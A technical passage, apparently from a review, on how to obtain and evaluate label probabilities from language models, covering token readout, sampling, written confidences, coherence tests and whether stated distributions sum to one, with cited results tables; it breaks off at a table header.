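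The last column of the table comes from applying softmax to probabilities, which is an easy mistake to make. Softmax is meant for logits, which can be any size. Exponentiating probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, gives values between 1 and 2.72, so no label can end up more than 2.72 times as probable as another. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, point out that the distortion is greatest when the labels' probabilities are small. If two labels have probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001, dividing each by their total gives 0.8 and 0.2, but softmax gives 0.501 and 0.499.

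Cheng Wang and colleagues prove a general limit. If a list of K probabilities already sums to one and goes through another softmax, each result q satisfies

$$\frac{1}{K-1+e} \le q \le \frac{e}{K-1+e}$$

A label reaches the upper limit when its probability is 1 and all the others are 0, because its exponential is then e and each of the other K − 1 exponentials is 1. The limit is 0.58 with three labels and 0.044 with sixty intents, so a model that gave one of the sixty intents a probability of 1 would appear to have given it less than 5%.

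### Long labels and missing tokens

Many labels take more than one token. Gupta and colleagues had models complete sentences about coin flips, and some of the models split "tails" into "t" and "ails". The probability of such a label is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model using a five-point sentiment scale gives "very" a probability of 0.30, and after "very" gives "positive" 0.9 and "negative" 0.1. Then "very positive" gets 0.27 and "very negative" gets 0.03. The first token's probability alone doesn't distinguish these two labels, or intents such as "audio_volume_down" and "audio_volume_mute".

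To get the product for every label, one has to run the model along each label's tokens. This is fairly easy with an open model on one's own hardware, but a commercial service usually gives probabilities only along the reply the model actually wrote, so the probabilities of the other labels' later tokens aren't available. Merdjanovska and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the log-probabilities of the chosen label's tokens. In the example, this gives "very positive" a confidence of 0.52, the square root of 0.27. This score is usable for one answer, but such scores don't form a distribution over the labels.

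Another option is to give each label a one-token code. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini mark each of five moral themes in a text with 1 or 0 and compared the probabilities of the two digits. In one example, these were 0.697 for "1" and 0.301 for "0", which renormalise to about 0.70 and 0.30.

The service gave Chen and colleagues only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. When one of the digits was missing, they treated its probability as zero and gave the other digit 1.0. With two labels this is usually a small error, although the zero causes the same problem for log loss as a zero the model writes in its answer. With sixty labels, each coded as a single token, at least forty would always be missing. It seems better to use the probability of the twentieth token as an upper bound for each missing one, since a missing token can't be more probable than that.

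### Repeated samples

Sampling requires no access to token probabilities. If the reply is only a label and the sampling temperature is 1, each label's share of the samples approaches its token probability as the number of samples grows, so sampling measures the same thing more slowly. A lower temperature would make the shares more extreme.

Samples also come on a grid. With n samples every share is a multiple of 1/n, so four samples allow five values and twenty allow 21, which is fewer than Nova Pro wrote. The shares are noisy too. If a label's true probability is p, the typical error of its share is

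$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a label with a true probability of 0.7, the standard error of the sampled frequency is 0.23 with four samples, 0.10 with twenty and 0.05 with a hundred. Rare labels often don't appear at all. A label with a probability of 0.02 is missing from a set of twenty samples about two times in three. Estimating a full distribution over sixty intents would take a very large number of samples.

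Sampling has an advantage over token probabilities when the model reasons before it answers, because each sample follows a new line of reasoning that may end at a different label. Token probabilities read at the end of one line of reasoning mostly reflect the conclusion the model has just reached. Merdjanovska and colleagues' results with Qwen3-32B fit this explanation. They used AUROC, averaged over four datasets, to measure how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones. Without reasoning, token probabilities scored 0.623 and agreement among four sampled labels scored 0.573. With reasoning, token probabilities scored 0.529, barely better than chance, and agreement scored 0.622. A single confidence written by the model scored about 0.66 in both settings, higher than either of the other methods.

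### Do the alternatives separate the classes better?

The best evidence for token readout comes from Proboszcz and Cichosz. They had four open models (two versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) predict, without worked examples, whether an expert had kept a medical abstract for further reading. The abstracts came in fifteen sets, each from a review of a group of drugs. Average AUPRC was 0.228 when the models gave a bare yes or no, 0.257 when they wrote a score, and 0.362 with the token readout. A random order would score roughly 0.19, since about 19% of abstracts were positive in an average set. The token readout beat the written score on all fifteen sets.

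The difference is large and consistent, but the written score was a whole number from 0 to 5. Those six values are fewer than the models tend to use when asked for a probability. The result is therefore weaker evidence about full written distributions than about crude ratings. AUPRC also depends only on how the scores rank the texts, so it doesn't measure calibration.

Merdjanovska and colleagues tested written confidence more fairly. They used four datasets: SST-2 for sentiment, a five-point version of the same task, Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics, and shop search results graded on four levels of relevance. They scored each method by the area under its accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected, starting with the least confident.

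The result depends heavily on how one connects the points on the curve. Suppose all four sampled labels agree on 80% of the texts. These texts have the same confidence, so a user can only keep them all or reject them all. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1.0 when everything has been rejected, and many researchers draw a straight line up to that point. The line implies that rejecting half of the unanimous answers would raise accuracy, but the user has no basis for choosing which half to reject. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy flat until the next actual threshold.

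The table gives the averages for Qwen3-32B without reasoning. Cost is relative to asking for a bare label.

| Method | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, stepwise | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of four sampled labels | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| One written confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Two guesses with a confidence each | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
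| Average of four written confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Token readout | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |

Changing the interpolation moves label sampling from first place to last. The token readout has so many thresholds that both ways of drawing the curve give it the same score, and it rises from last to third. Label sampling also falls from first of four methods to last with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which the paper had no token probabilities.

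Even with the fairer scoring, the case for token readout is weak on these datasets. It beats a single written confidence by one point on AUARC and loses on AUROC and ECE. The disagreement with the biomedical study probably has several causes. Proboszcz and Cichosz used yes-or-no labels and gave the written score very few levels, while Merdjanovska and colleagues used longer labels, for which their averaged readout is a rough measure.

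Repeated calls seem to work best when the model writes a probability each time. In the pooled data of Beyazit and colleagues, averaging twenty written probabilities gave an AUPRC of 0.78. Using the share of twenty sampled labels as the score gave 0.73, no better than a single written probability. Counting labels loses information because a written 0.6 and a written 0.95 both count as one vote for the same label.

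### Weighting the digits

Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a way to combine written numbers with token probabilities. When a model writes "95", it has a probability for each digit it could have written in either position. Their method replaces the written digits with weighted averages:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8, 8 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.1. The tens contribute 10 × (6.3 + 2.4) = 87 and the units contribute 4.0 + 0.8 = 4.8, so the confidence becomes 91.8 instead of 95. Another review for which the model wrote 95 will usually have slightly different digit probabilities, so the two reviews will no longer be tied.

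On SST-2, this raised the number of distinct confidences from eight to 630. To reach 98% accuracy, a user would have to send 28.1% of the reviews to human readers instead of 39.7%. Across the four datasets, stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, slightly above the 0.734 for averaging four written confidences. The cost stayed at 1.7 times that of a bare label, since the model writes the same reply. ECE hardly changed (0.235 to 0.234), so the method ranks the answers better without making the model less overconfident.

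The formula treats the two digits as independent, which they aren't. If a model is evenly split between 90 and 85 and writes the 9, the units digit that follows is 0, so the formula gives 85 instead of the correct average, 87.5. An exact calculation would require running the model again after every possible tens digit. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept the error because the tens digit matters much more.

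The method was tested on a single confidence number. Applying it to a stated distribution would require weighting the digits of each label's number and then renormalising, because the weighted numbers might not sum to one.

### Access and post-training

Token readout and digit weighting both require token probabilities, and many services don't provide them. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock as services without them. Proboszcz and Cichosz, writing in March 2026, describe GPT-4.1 as the last OpenAI series to offer them.

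Reports from OpenAI users in early 2026 are more mixed. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5.4 returned the 20 most probable tokens when reasoning was off, but GPT-5.4 mini did not. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted token probabilities as a confidence signal for class labels reports getting them from both models with reasoning off, but getting an empty list after enforcing a fixed JSON format. That is an awkward trade-off for a classifier, since a fixed format is a convenient way to keep the model to the label set.

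A service may also return meaningless values. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3's official interface returned a log-probability of −9999 for every candidate token, effectively a probability of zero. None of these restrictions apply to an open model run on one's own machine.

Another objection is that training a language model to be a chat assistant can distort its probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why a base model, which has only had its initial training on text, should be well calibrated. This training minimises log loss. If the model put 70% of its probability on answers with a certain meaning and those answers were right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by moving some of that probability to other answers. Training should remove such errors, as long as the model can predict from the question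 alone what answer it is likely to give.

To test this, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the most common answer's share of the samples with how often that answer was right. In more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including very small ones. Models with further training were often overconfident. For one family based on Mistral 7B, calibration stayed fairly good after training on example answers, which also uses log loss. It became much worse after DPO, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others.

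Step-by-step reasoning also hurt calibration. It made base models underconfident on school mathematics, where their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

Nakkiran and colleagues studied open-ended questions, but the argument from log loss should also apply to label tokens. If it does, token probabilities are most trustworthy in base models, which few people use as classifiers. That would also help explain why Tian and colleagues found chat models' written probabilities better calibrated than the frequencies of their sampled answers.

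Token probabilities can be biased too. When Gupta and colleagues asked models to complete "I flipped a coin and it landed on", every model favoured "heads". Base models gave it roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias for the coin. A token readout measures how likely a word is to come next, so a familiar label may get a higher probability for reasons unrelated to the text.

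Examples in the prompt can reduce this problem. In the coin experiments, the probabilities moved towards the right values as the prompt included more flips. In the biomedical study, three labelled abstracts similar to the one in question raised the token readout's average AUPRC from 0.36 to about 0.47, whereas three abstracts chosen at random left it at 0.36.

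## The case that probabilities must also agree from one question to the next

In the advertising question described earlier, Qwen3-4B only had to subtract from its weakest options to bring the total down to one. Some researchers therefore regard a total of one as weak evidence that a model has a settled estimate, because it can follow an instruction about arithmetic without having one. They prefer to ask the model equivalent questions in separate conversations, where it can't see its other answers, and check whether the numbers match.

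### Three rules and one review

Suppose a model assigns the review "Good food, slow service" probabilities of 0.5 for positive, 0.3 for neutral and 0.2 for negative. If the model is coherent, these probabilities determine its answers to other questions about the same review.

| Question in a fresh conversation | Coherent answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that this review is not negative? | 0.8 | An event and its complement sum to one |
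| The labels are "positive or neutral" and "negative". How likely is each? | 0.8 and 0.2 | A merged class equals the sum of its parts |
| The labels are negative, neutral and positive. How likely is each? | 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | Reordering the labels changes nothing |

The complement of an event is the event not happening. If the model gave "negative" 0.2 and "not negative" 0.9 instead of 0.8, the two probabilities would sum to 1.1, a complement gap of 0.1.

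The rules apply only if the new question means the same as the old one, which is harder to guarantee with labels than it looks. Merging positive and neutral into a class called "satisfied" changes the question, since a neutral reviewer may not be satisfied. A model that gives this class 0.6 hasn't broken any rule. This is probably one reason researchers mostly run such tests on dice, invented populations and factual questions, and rarely on sentiments or intents.

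### How contradictory probabilities lose money

The traditional betting argument for coherence treats a probability as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A model that gives an event 0.7 should therefore accept a price of $0.70 whether it is buying or selling the ticket. Suppose the model gives 0.7 to "this review is negative" and, in another conversation, 0.5 to "this review is not negative". A bookmaker can then sell it both tickets for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so the model loses $0.20 whether or not the review is negative.

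| | Review is negative | Review is not negative |
|---|---|---|
| Price of both tickets | −$1.20 | −$1.20 |
| Payout on "negative" | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Payout on "not negative" | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Result for the model | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.3, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the model for $0.70 and collect $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses whatever happens a *Dutch book*. The model avoids one with these two tickets only if their prices add up to exactly $1. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of a model that makes investments and assigns a probability of 0.6 to a price going up and 0.6 to it going down. Other traders could repeatedly take money from it.

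Contradictory probabilities are also less accurate than they need to be, which matters even though most classifiers never bet. Subtracting 0.1 from each number in the example gives 0.6 and 0.4. This lowers the total squared error from 0.34 to 0.32 if the review is negative, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is not. In general, if two complementary probabilities sum to 1 + g, subtracting g/2 from each lowers the total squared error by g²/2, whichever outcome is true.

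Renormalising does not guarantee this. Dividing 0.7 and 0.5 by 1.2 gives 0.583 and 0.417, and if the review is negative, the squared error is 0.347, slightly higher than before.

### An early result and a pull towards one half

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA 2. They took 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. For each pair they asked separately for the probability of each event, of both together, of at least one, and of one without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that equal zero for any coherent model, such as

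$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

This is the merged-class rule again, since "A or B" consists of A plus the part of B outside A. All four models broke such rules in a regular way. Sums with equally many added and subtracted terms averaged near zero. Sums with one extra added term came out positive, and sums with two extra came out higher still. The larger models got closer to zero than the smaller ones, but none was fully coherent.

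People show the same pattern, and Zhu and Griffiths borrow an explanation from psychology. On this account, the model behaves as if it combined N remembered cases with a prior of strength β, which pulls every estimate towards one half. If the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With N = 8 and β = 1, this comes to 0.8θ + 0.1. For the restaurant review, it turns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26, so three separate yes-or-no questions would give a total of 1.10. With K labels the total would be 0.8 + 0.1K, or 6.8 for sixty intents. The complement test, the simplest test of coherence, would not detect this problem however many labels there are, because 0.8θ + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1 always sum to one.

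This explanation is uncertain, because the data fit about as well with an account in which random noise distorts coherent estimates. The answers did vary when Zhu and Griffiths asked the same question five times at a sampling temperature of 1, most of all when their average was near one half.

### A thousand small worlds with known answers

Nobody knows the correct probability of a cold, rainy day well enough to grade these answers, so the 2024 study could measure coherence but not accuracy. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, measured both by inventing 1,000 small worlds in which they could calculate every probability exactly. Each world is a population divided into four groups, with a count for each group and, in most worlds, some evidence. If group i has count w and the evidence has probability ℓ in that group, then the group's probability is

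$$q_i = \frac{w_i \ell_i}{\sum_j w_j \ell_j}$$

In one world, four groups have 67, 85, 9 and 79 members, and the probabilities of a sensor reading for members of these groups are 1/2, 9/10, 1 and 1/2, respectively. Multiplying each count by its probability gives weights of 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5, which add up to 158.5. Given that reading, the probability that a randomly drawn member belongs to one of the first two groups is therefore 110/158.5, or 0.694. The request contains all the numbers needed for this calculation.

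Chen and Li sent up to twelve requests about each world to four combinations of model and interface. Jev is a hosted decision service with one interface for the probability of a single event (called Event here) and another for the probabilities of several options (called Choice). Kev is an open model with an added output layer that assigns probabilities to the options in the request. The other two were the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B, which Chen and Li scored by token readout.

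So the main results don't cover probabilities that a chat model writes as text, but they are still relevant because token readout and purpose-built probability outputs are the obvious alternatives for someone who distrusts written numbers. The table gives average differences, where zero is perfect. For whole distributions, the difference is the total variation distance introduced earlier.

| Comparison | Jev | Kev | Qwen, base | Qwen, post-trained |
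|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution and exact answer | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Event plus complement, and one | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Merged class and sum of its parts | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Event alone and as one of two options | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Same options in another order | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Exact repeat of the question | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

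The merged-class row is the most direct evidence for the view that a valid list is not enough. All the full distributions behind it had passed a check that they summed to one, but the sum of the separate classes' probabilities still differed from the model's answer about the merged class by 0.18 to 0.36 on average.

The complement gap of 0.80 for post-trained Qwen is extreme. Its probabilities for an event and its complement added up to 1.80 on average and never less than 1.57, so it gave both more than half every time. When Chen and Li reversed the order of "yes" and "no" and swapped the codes that stood for them, the gap fell to 0.44. Much of the gap was therefore due to how they presented the answers, though they can't say which of the two changes mattered. The base model put only about 1% of its next-token probability on the permitted answer codes, so its renormalised figures describe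 a tiny part of its predictions.

Greater coherence didn't always come with greater accuracy. Kev's full distributions were the most accurate, but its complement gap was more than five times Jev's. On the probability of a single event, Jev was more accurate, with an average error of 0.19 compared with Kev's 0.29, but its two interfaces disagreed three times as much as Kev's.

### When the disagreement changes a decision

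For the event with probability 0.694, Jev's Event interface gave 0.84 and its Choice interface gave 0.97. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one, and 0.10 for deferring to someone else. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least 0.90. A user of the Event interface would defer and take the penalty of 0.10, while a user of the Choice interface would answer yes and face an expected penalty of 0.306.

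Chen and Li picked this example afterwards to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Overall, at the same costs, switching between the two interfaces changed the decision on 32.8% of Jev's pairs, 34.2% of post-trained Qwen's and 14.9% of Kev's. The base model's decision never changed, but only because its probabilities were never high enough to justify an answer.

Both of Jev's numbers in the example are too high, which shows how much error a comparison between answers can miss. If two answers p and p′ concern an event with true probability q, their average error is at least half the gap between them:

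$$\frac{|p-q| + |p'-q|}{2} \ge \frac{|p-p'|}{2}$$

Here the gap means the average error must be at least 0.065, but the actual average is 0.211. Across the four combinations, this lower bound accounted for between 11% (Kev) and 52% (Jev) of the average error. Both answers shared the rest. Averaging the two answers removes the disagreement, but at these costs it gave Jev's users slightly worse decisions than the Event interface alone, with an expected cost of 0.0989 compared with 0.0965.

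In a smaller part of the study, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B wrote their probabilities as JSON for 200 of the worlds. The average complement gap was 0.48 for Mistral and 0.20 for OLMo, counting only the worlds in which both answers were valid (139 for Mistral and 103 for OLMo). Both are small, older models. With token readout, their gaps were 0.65 and 0.20, so reading the probabilities from the tokens didn't solve the problem.

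Another check compared post-trained Qwen's written probabilities with its token readout. The written probabilities were all valid, but they differed from the readout by 0.17 on average, enough to change 58% of decisions. At least for this model, "the model's probability" is ambiguous unless the method for obtaining it is specified.

### Frontier models pass the simple tests

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports much better results for current chat models that reason before writing their answers. Potash asked seven of them for probabilities in separate calls. The probabilities for an exhaustive set of alternatives nearly always summed to about one, and the median deviation was 0.02 or less for every model. A few deviations could still be large, but the typical one is far smaller than gaps of 0.5 or 0.8.

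The harder test used the law of total probability, which says how to average over a cause that nobody has observed. Suppose the writer of "Good food, slow service" cares mostly about food with probability 0.75 and mostly about service with probability 0.25. If the review is negative with probability 0.1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, its overall probability of being negative is

$$0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.20$$

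A model that gives these four component probabilities and then puts the overall probability at 0.4 is incoherent, even though the probabilities in each pair of alternatives sum to one. In Potash's questions, the hidden cause might be which fault a machine has, or whether a news source is careful, which the model has to judge from the source's record. Potash compared the model's direct answer with the answer calculated from its component probabilities.

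The table gives the differences in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near a probability of one half, 0.1 on this scale is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate persistent inconsistency from variation caused by phrasing.

| Model | Average difference | Persistent part | Variation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
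| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent part is a root-mean-square, which gives large differences more weight, so it can exceed the average. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average difference was under two percentage points, which is small enough for most purposes. Gemini and GLM had the same average, but GLM's differences mostly scattered around zero when the wording changed, so averaging several answers should help. Gemini's differences persisted, and asking again would not remove them.

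Coherence depended heavily on the kind of question. When the question supplied every number and had a single hidden cause, all seven models were nearly coherent. The differences were largest when the question described sources only in words such as "usually" and the claim had several linked parts, averaging 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. These verbal questions are probably the better guide to classification, because texts to be classified don't come with numbers either, although a typical sentiment label involves fewer steps. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. The two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning, and when a model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more coherent.

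*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026) applies the same law to populations. It splits a population into smaller and smaller groups, asks models about each group, and combines the answers into an estimate for the whole. A model violates the law if, for example, it estimates that 60% of all readers would call a review positive, but only 50% of younger readers and 40% of older ones, because no mixture of the two groups can produce 60%. The paper reports widespread violations among frontier models. When models answered as particular kinds of people, the combined estimates were often closer to human data than the direct estimates, a pattern the paper calls the "macro fallacy".

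That would be useful for predicting how readers divide over a label, but it doesn't seem to work everywhere. In Potash's questions, the answer calculated from the components was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. This may be because models know more about particular groups of people than about whole populations, whereas breaking a calculation into parts mostly adds chances to make a mistake.

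### Passing a test by always being certain

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports that models are less confident about a logically easier question 31% of the time, which is probably the most quoted figure in this debate. Its set of tests, CoherenceBench, uses questions with two steps, such as naming the birthplace of a film's director. If the model learns who the director is, only the second step remains, so its confidence should not fall.

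The 31% comes from one model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, with confidence measured as the share of 16 sampled replies that agreed, not as a probability the model wrote. When the same model stated its confidence, only 4.9% of the answers broke the rule, because it stated near-certainty about almost everything. If every confidence is 1.0, the easier question never gets a lower confidence than the harder one.

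Matta and colleagues show this with another test, on short factual questions. The 16 replies to a question often included several different answers, and a follow-up asked the model how likely each was to be right. Only one answer can be correct, so the confidences should total at most one. Their total differed from one by 5.06 on average, which means it was typically around six. Sampled shares pass this test automatically because they are fractions of the same 16 replies. Each method therefore looks coherent on the test that suits it, and a single coherence score would depend more on the choice of test than on the model.

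It may also be possible to train models to be coherent. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning method that penalises a model when its answers allow a Dutch book. They report that it improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did, including on kinds of question outside the training data.

### Asking about both sides at once

A natural objection is that asking separate questions makes consistency artificially hard. People who state the chance of rain and the chance of no rain in the same sentence rarely contradict themselves, and a user can likewise ask a model for both probabilities at once.

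Zhu and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2 9B on 480 questions about dice, each paired with its complement. One question might be about the chance that several rolls add up to more than 15, and its complement about the chance that they don't. They first asked the two questions separately and told the model to give only an "intuitive" probability. They then put both questions into one prompt and let the model reason before giving the two probabilities.

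| Method | Average complement gap | Mean squared error | Correlation with true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | 0.14 | 0.093 | 0.73 |
| Separate questions, then renormalised | 0.00 | 0.101 | 0.71 |
| Both questions together, with reasoning | about 0 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

The gap disappeared in both of the lower rows, but for different reasons. Renormalising removed it by arithmetic alone and left accuracy about the same or slightly worse. Asking the questions together made the answers clearly more accurate, so the model did more than adjust two numbers to fit a total.

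Not all of the improvement can be credited to seeing both questions, because the new prompt also let the model reason, and reasoning is enough to work out the probability of a dice roll. Zhu and colleagues did not test reasoning on separate questions, which would have distinguished the two effects. Potash's models did reason about separate questions, and their simple sums nearly always came out right. This suggests that reasoning alone can produce much of the improvement, though those models are also far stronger than Gemma 2 9B.

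The joint prompt is a good way to get better numbers, but it doesn't answer the original objection, because it doesn't show that the model would give the same numbers elsewhere. A model that has just written 0.3 for an event can write 0.7 for its complement without considering the complement, since this is the same constraint as making a list sum to one. To show that the 0.3 is a stable estimate, someone would have to ask about the complement, or about a merged class, in a new conversation and get a matching answer.

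Zhu and colleagues' main proposal for avoiding this problem is to compute probabilities from the model's internal representations. They trained a small network on Gemma's representations of the questions so that reversing the sign of one variable turned the representation of an event into that of its complement. Probabilities computed from this variable had an average gap of 0.04 on new dice questions and were about as accurate as the ones Gemma wrote. The model's internal state may therefore contain a more consistent estimate than its text, but the network was built to favour complementary answers, and questions about dice differ greatly from questions about intents or emotions.

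### Does one fixed question need more?

Suppose a company sends every review through the same three-label prompt and passes those with a top probability below 0.9 to human readers. It never asks whether a review is "not negative", so a contradiction between the answers to the two questions would never affect its decisions. If it later needs the probability of "positive or neutral", it can add two numbers it already has. The company needs probabilities that are accurate for its own prompt, which it can check with labelled reviews. It doesn't need them to agree with the answers to other questions, so a model that fails the tests above could still serve it well.

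However, the company had to choose that prompt. If an equally reasonable prompt would have changed a third of its decisions, as happened with Jev's two interfaces, then results from one prompt are weak evidence about the model in general. A threshold fitted with one prompt may also be wrong for another. Coherence tests therefore matter more to people who compare models, revise prompts or publish results than to someone whose prompt never changes.

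Disagreement can also be a sign of error when there are no labels to check against. For all seven of Potash's models, larger differences went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some correlation is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Measuring disagreement also takes extra calls, and it may not work better than simpler methods. When Chen and Li kept only half of the cases for automatic answers, choosing those on which the two interfaces agreed best worked better for Jev than choosing the most confident ones, but not for the other three.

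Users who combine answers from separate questions do need coherence. Someone who asks sixty yes-or-no questions, one for each intent, may get probabilities that add up to far more than one. The same can happen when a system assigns parts of a problem to different models. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* reports that, for some sets of alternatives, the models' probabilities added up to more than twice the possible total. Telling the models about this limit reduced the excess but didn't remove it, presumably because none had access to the others' numbers. The paper corrects the combined numbers afterwards with a fixed calculation.

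A model's probabilities can also disagree with its actions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, propose a test for this in medical diagnosis. They ask a model for the probability of a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Suppose the model gives several patients a probability of 0.3 but recommends action more often for those who later turn out to be ill. Its decisions must then draw on information that the stated probability leaves out. This can't happen when a classifier's decisions come from applying a fixed threshold to its probabilities. It matters when a model both reports probabilities and decides what to do, because a person who reads only the 0.3 would misjudge what the model will do.

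## Do the answers sum to one and keep to the label set?

Language models sometimes give a list of probabilities that doesn't sum to one or leaves out a label. Models from 2023 and 2024 did this fairly often. Current models rarely do it with three or four labels, but there is little evidence about larger label sets.

### The first test

In October 2024, Cheng Wang and colleagues measured how often a model's numbers sum to one. For N texts and K labels, their success rate amounts to

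$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik} = 1\right)$$

where the indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the numbers for text i sum to one and 0 if they don't.

| Texts | Labels | Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8×7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | over 95% | 75.5% |
| Emotions | 6 | over 95% | 73.8% |
| Voice commands | 60 | lower | 57.8% |

On the film reviews, the totals for all three models averaged close to one and varied little, so most of Mixtral's misses were probably small. The totals varied more on the other two datasets, especially for Mixtral. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 tended to lower the success rate on the voice commands, most of all for Claude 2. The researchers suggest that randomness causes more failures when label names take several tokens, as "transport_taxi" does. But a garbled name would change the total only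 if the parser dropped it, so random variation in the numbers seems at least as likely a cause.

After the reruns for refusals and extra text described earlier, a program could parse the answers for nearly every text. Mixtral had the most unusable answers, on 16 of 2,000 emotion texts and about 40 of 2,970 voice commands. Many of its parseable answers still didn't sum to one, but the calibration method the researchers applied next also renormalises them.

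### How close to one is close enough?

The formula has no tolerance, so applied literally it would reject some valid answers. Computers store decimals such as 0.7 in binary, with a tiny error. In double precision, adding 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 from left to right gives 0.9999999999999999, while adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 gives exactly 1. An exact test would therefore accept or reject the same distribution depending on the order of the labels.

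The sadness example quoted earlier (0.8 plus four times 0.05) comes to 1.0000000000000002 when added this way. Claude's numbers passed on more than 95% of the emotion texts, so the researchers presumably allowed for such rounding errors. These errors also can't explain much of Mixtral's failure on film reviews. The models mostly wrote one decimal, and with two labels, one-decimal pairs such as 0.7 and 0.3 all add up to exactly 1 in double precision.

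A tolerance of one in a million takes care of binary errors, but it doesn't cover the rounding that a model does when it writes its numbers. Three equal probabilities written to two decimals are 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33, which total 0.99. In general, if a model rounds K probabilities correctly to d decimals, the total can be off by as much as

$$\frac{K}{2}\times 10^{-d}$$

Rounding to two decimals can shift the total by up to 0.015 for three labels and 0.30 for sixty. A tolerance of 0.30 would let through almost any mistake, so it is better to ask for more decimals. An even split over sixty labels rounds to 0.02 each at two decimals, for a total of 1.20, and to 0.0167 each at four decimals, for a total of 1.002.

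### Why sixty labels are harder than two

Rounding is one reason long lists of probabilities fail to sum to one. Another is that a model writes the numbers one after another, and only one value for the last label will give the right total. If a model had a 1% chance of making an error on each number, it would get 98% of two-label answers right but only 55% of sixty-label answers.

Mixtral's results don't fit this simple picture. A success rate of 75.5% with two labels implies a 13% chance of a slip on each number. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand totals for sixty labels would be correct, but 57.8% of Mixtral's were, probably because most of the sixty numbers are zero. In the voice-command example quoted earlier, one label has 0.99 and another 0.01, which are easy to add up however many zeros follow.

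If this is right, the difficulty depends more on how many labels get some probability than on how many are in the set. The probabilities would then fail to sum to one most often on ambiguous texts, where a full distribution is most useful.

### Current models and short label sets

Wang and Li applied a much stricter rule in 2026. An answer had to contain the expected fields, with numbers between 0 and 1 that summed to within 10⁻⁶ of one. The models could write up to four decimals, so the tolerance covered only floating-point rounding errors. Three probabilities of 0.3333, for example, would have failed because they sum to 0.9999. Wang and Li excluded every invalid answer without repairing it or retrying the query.

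| Texts | Labels | Number of texts | Texts excluded |
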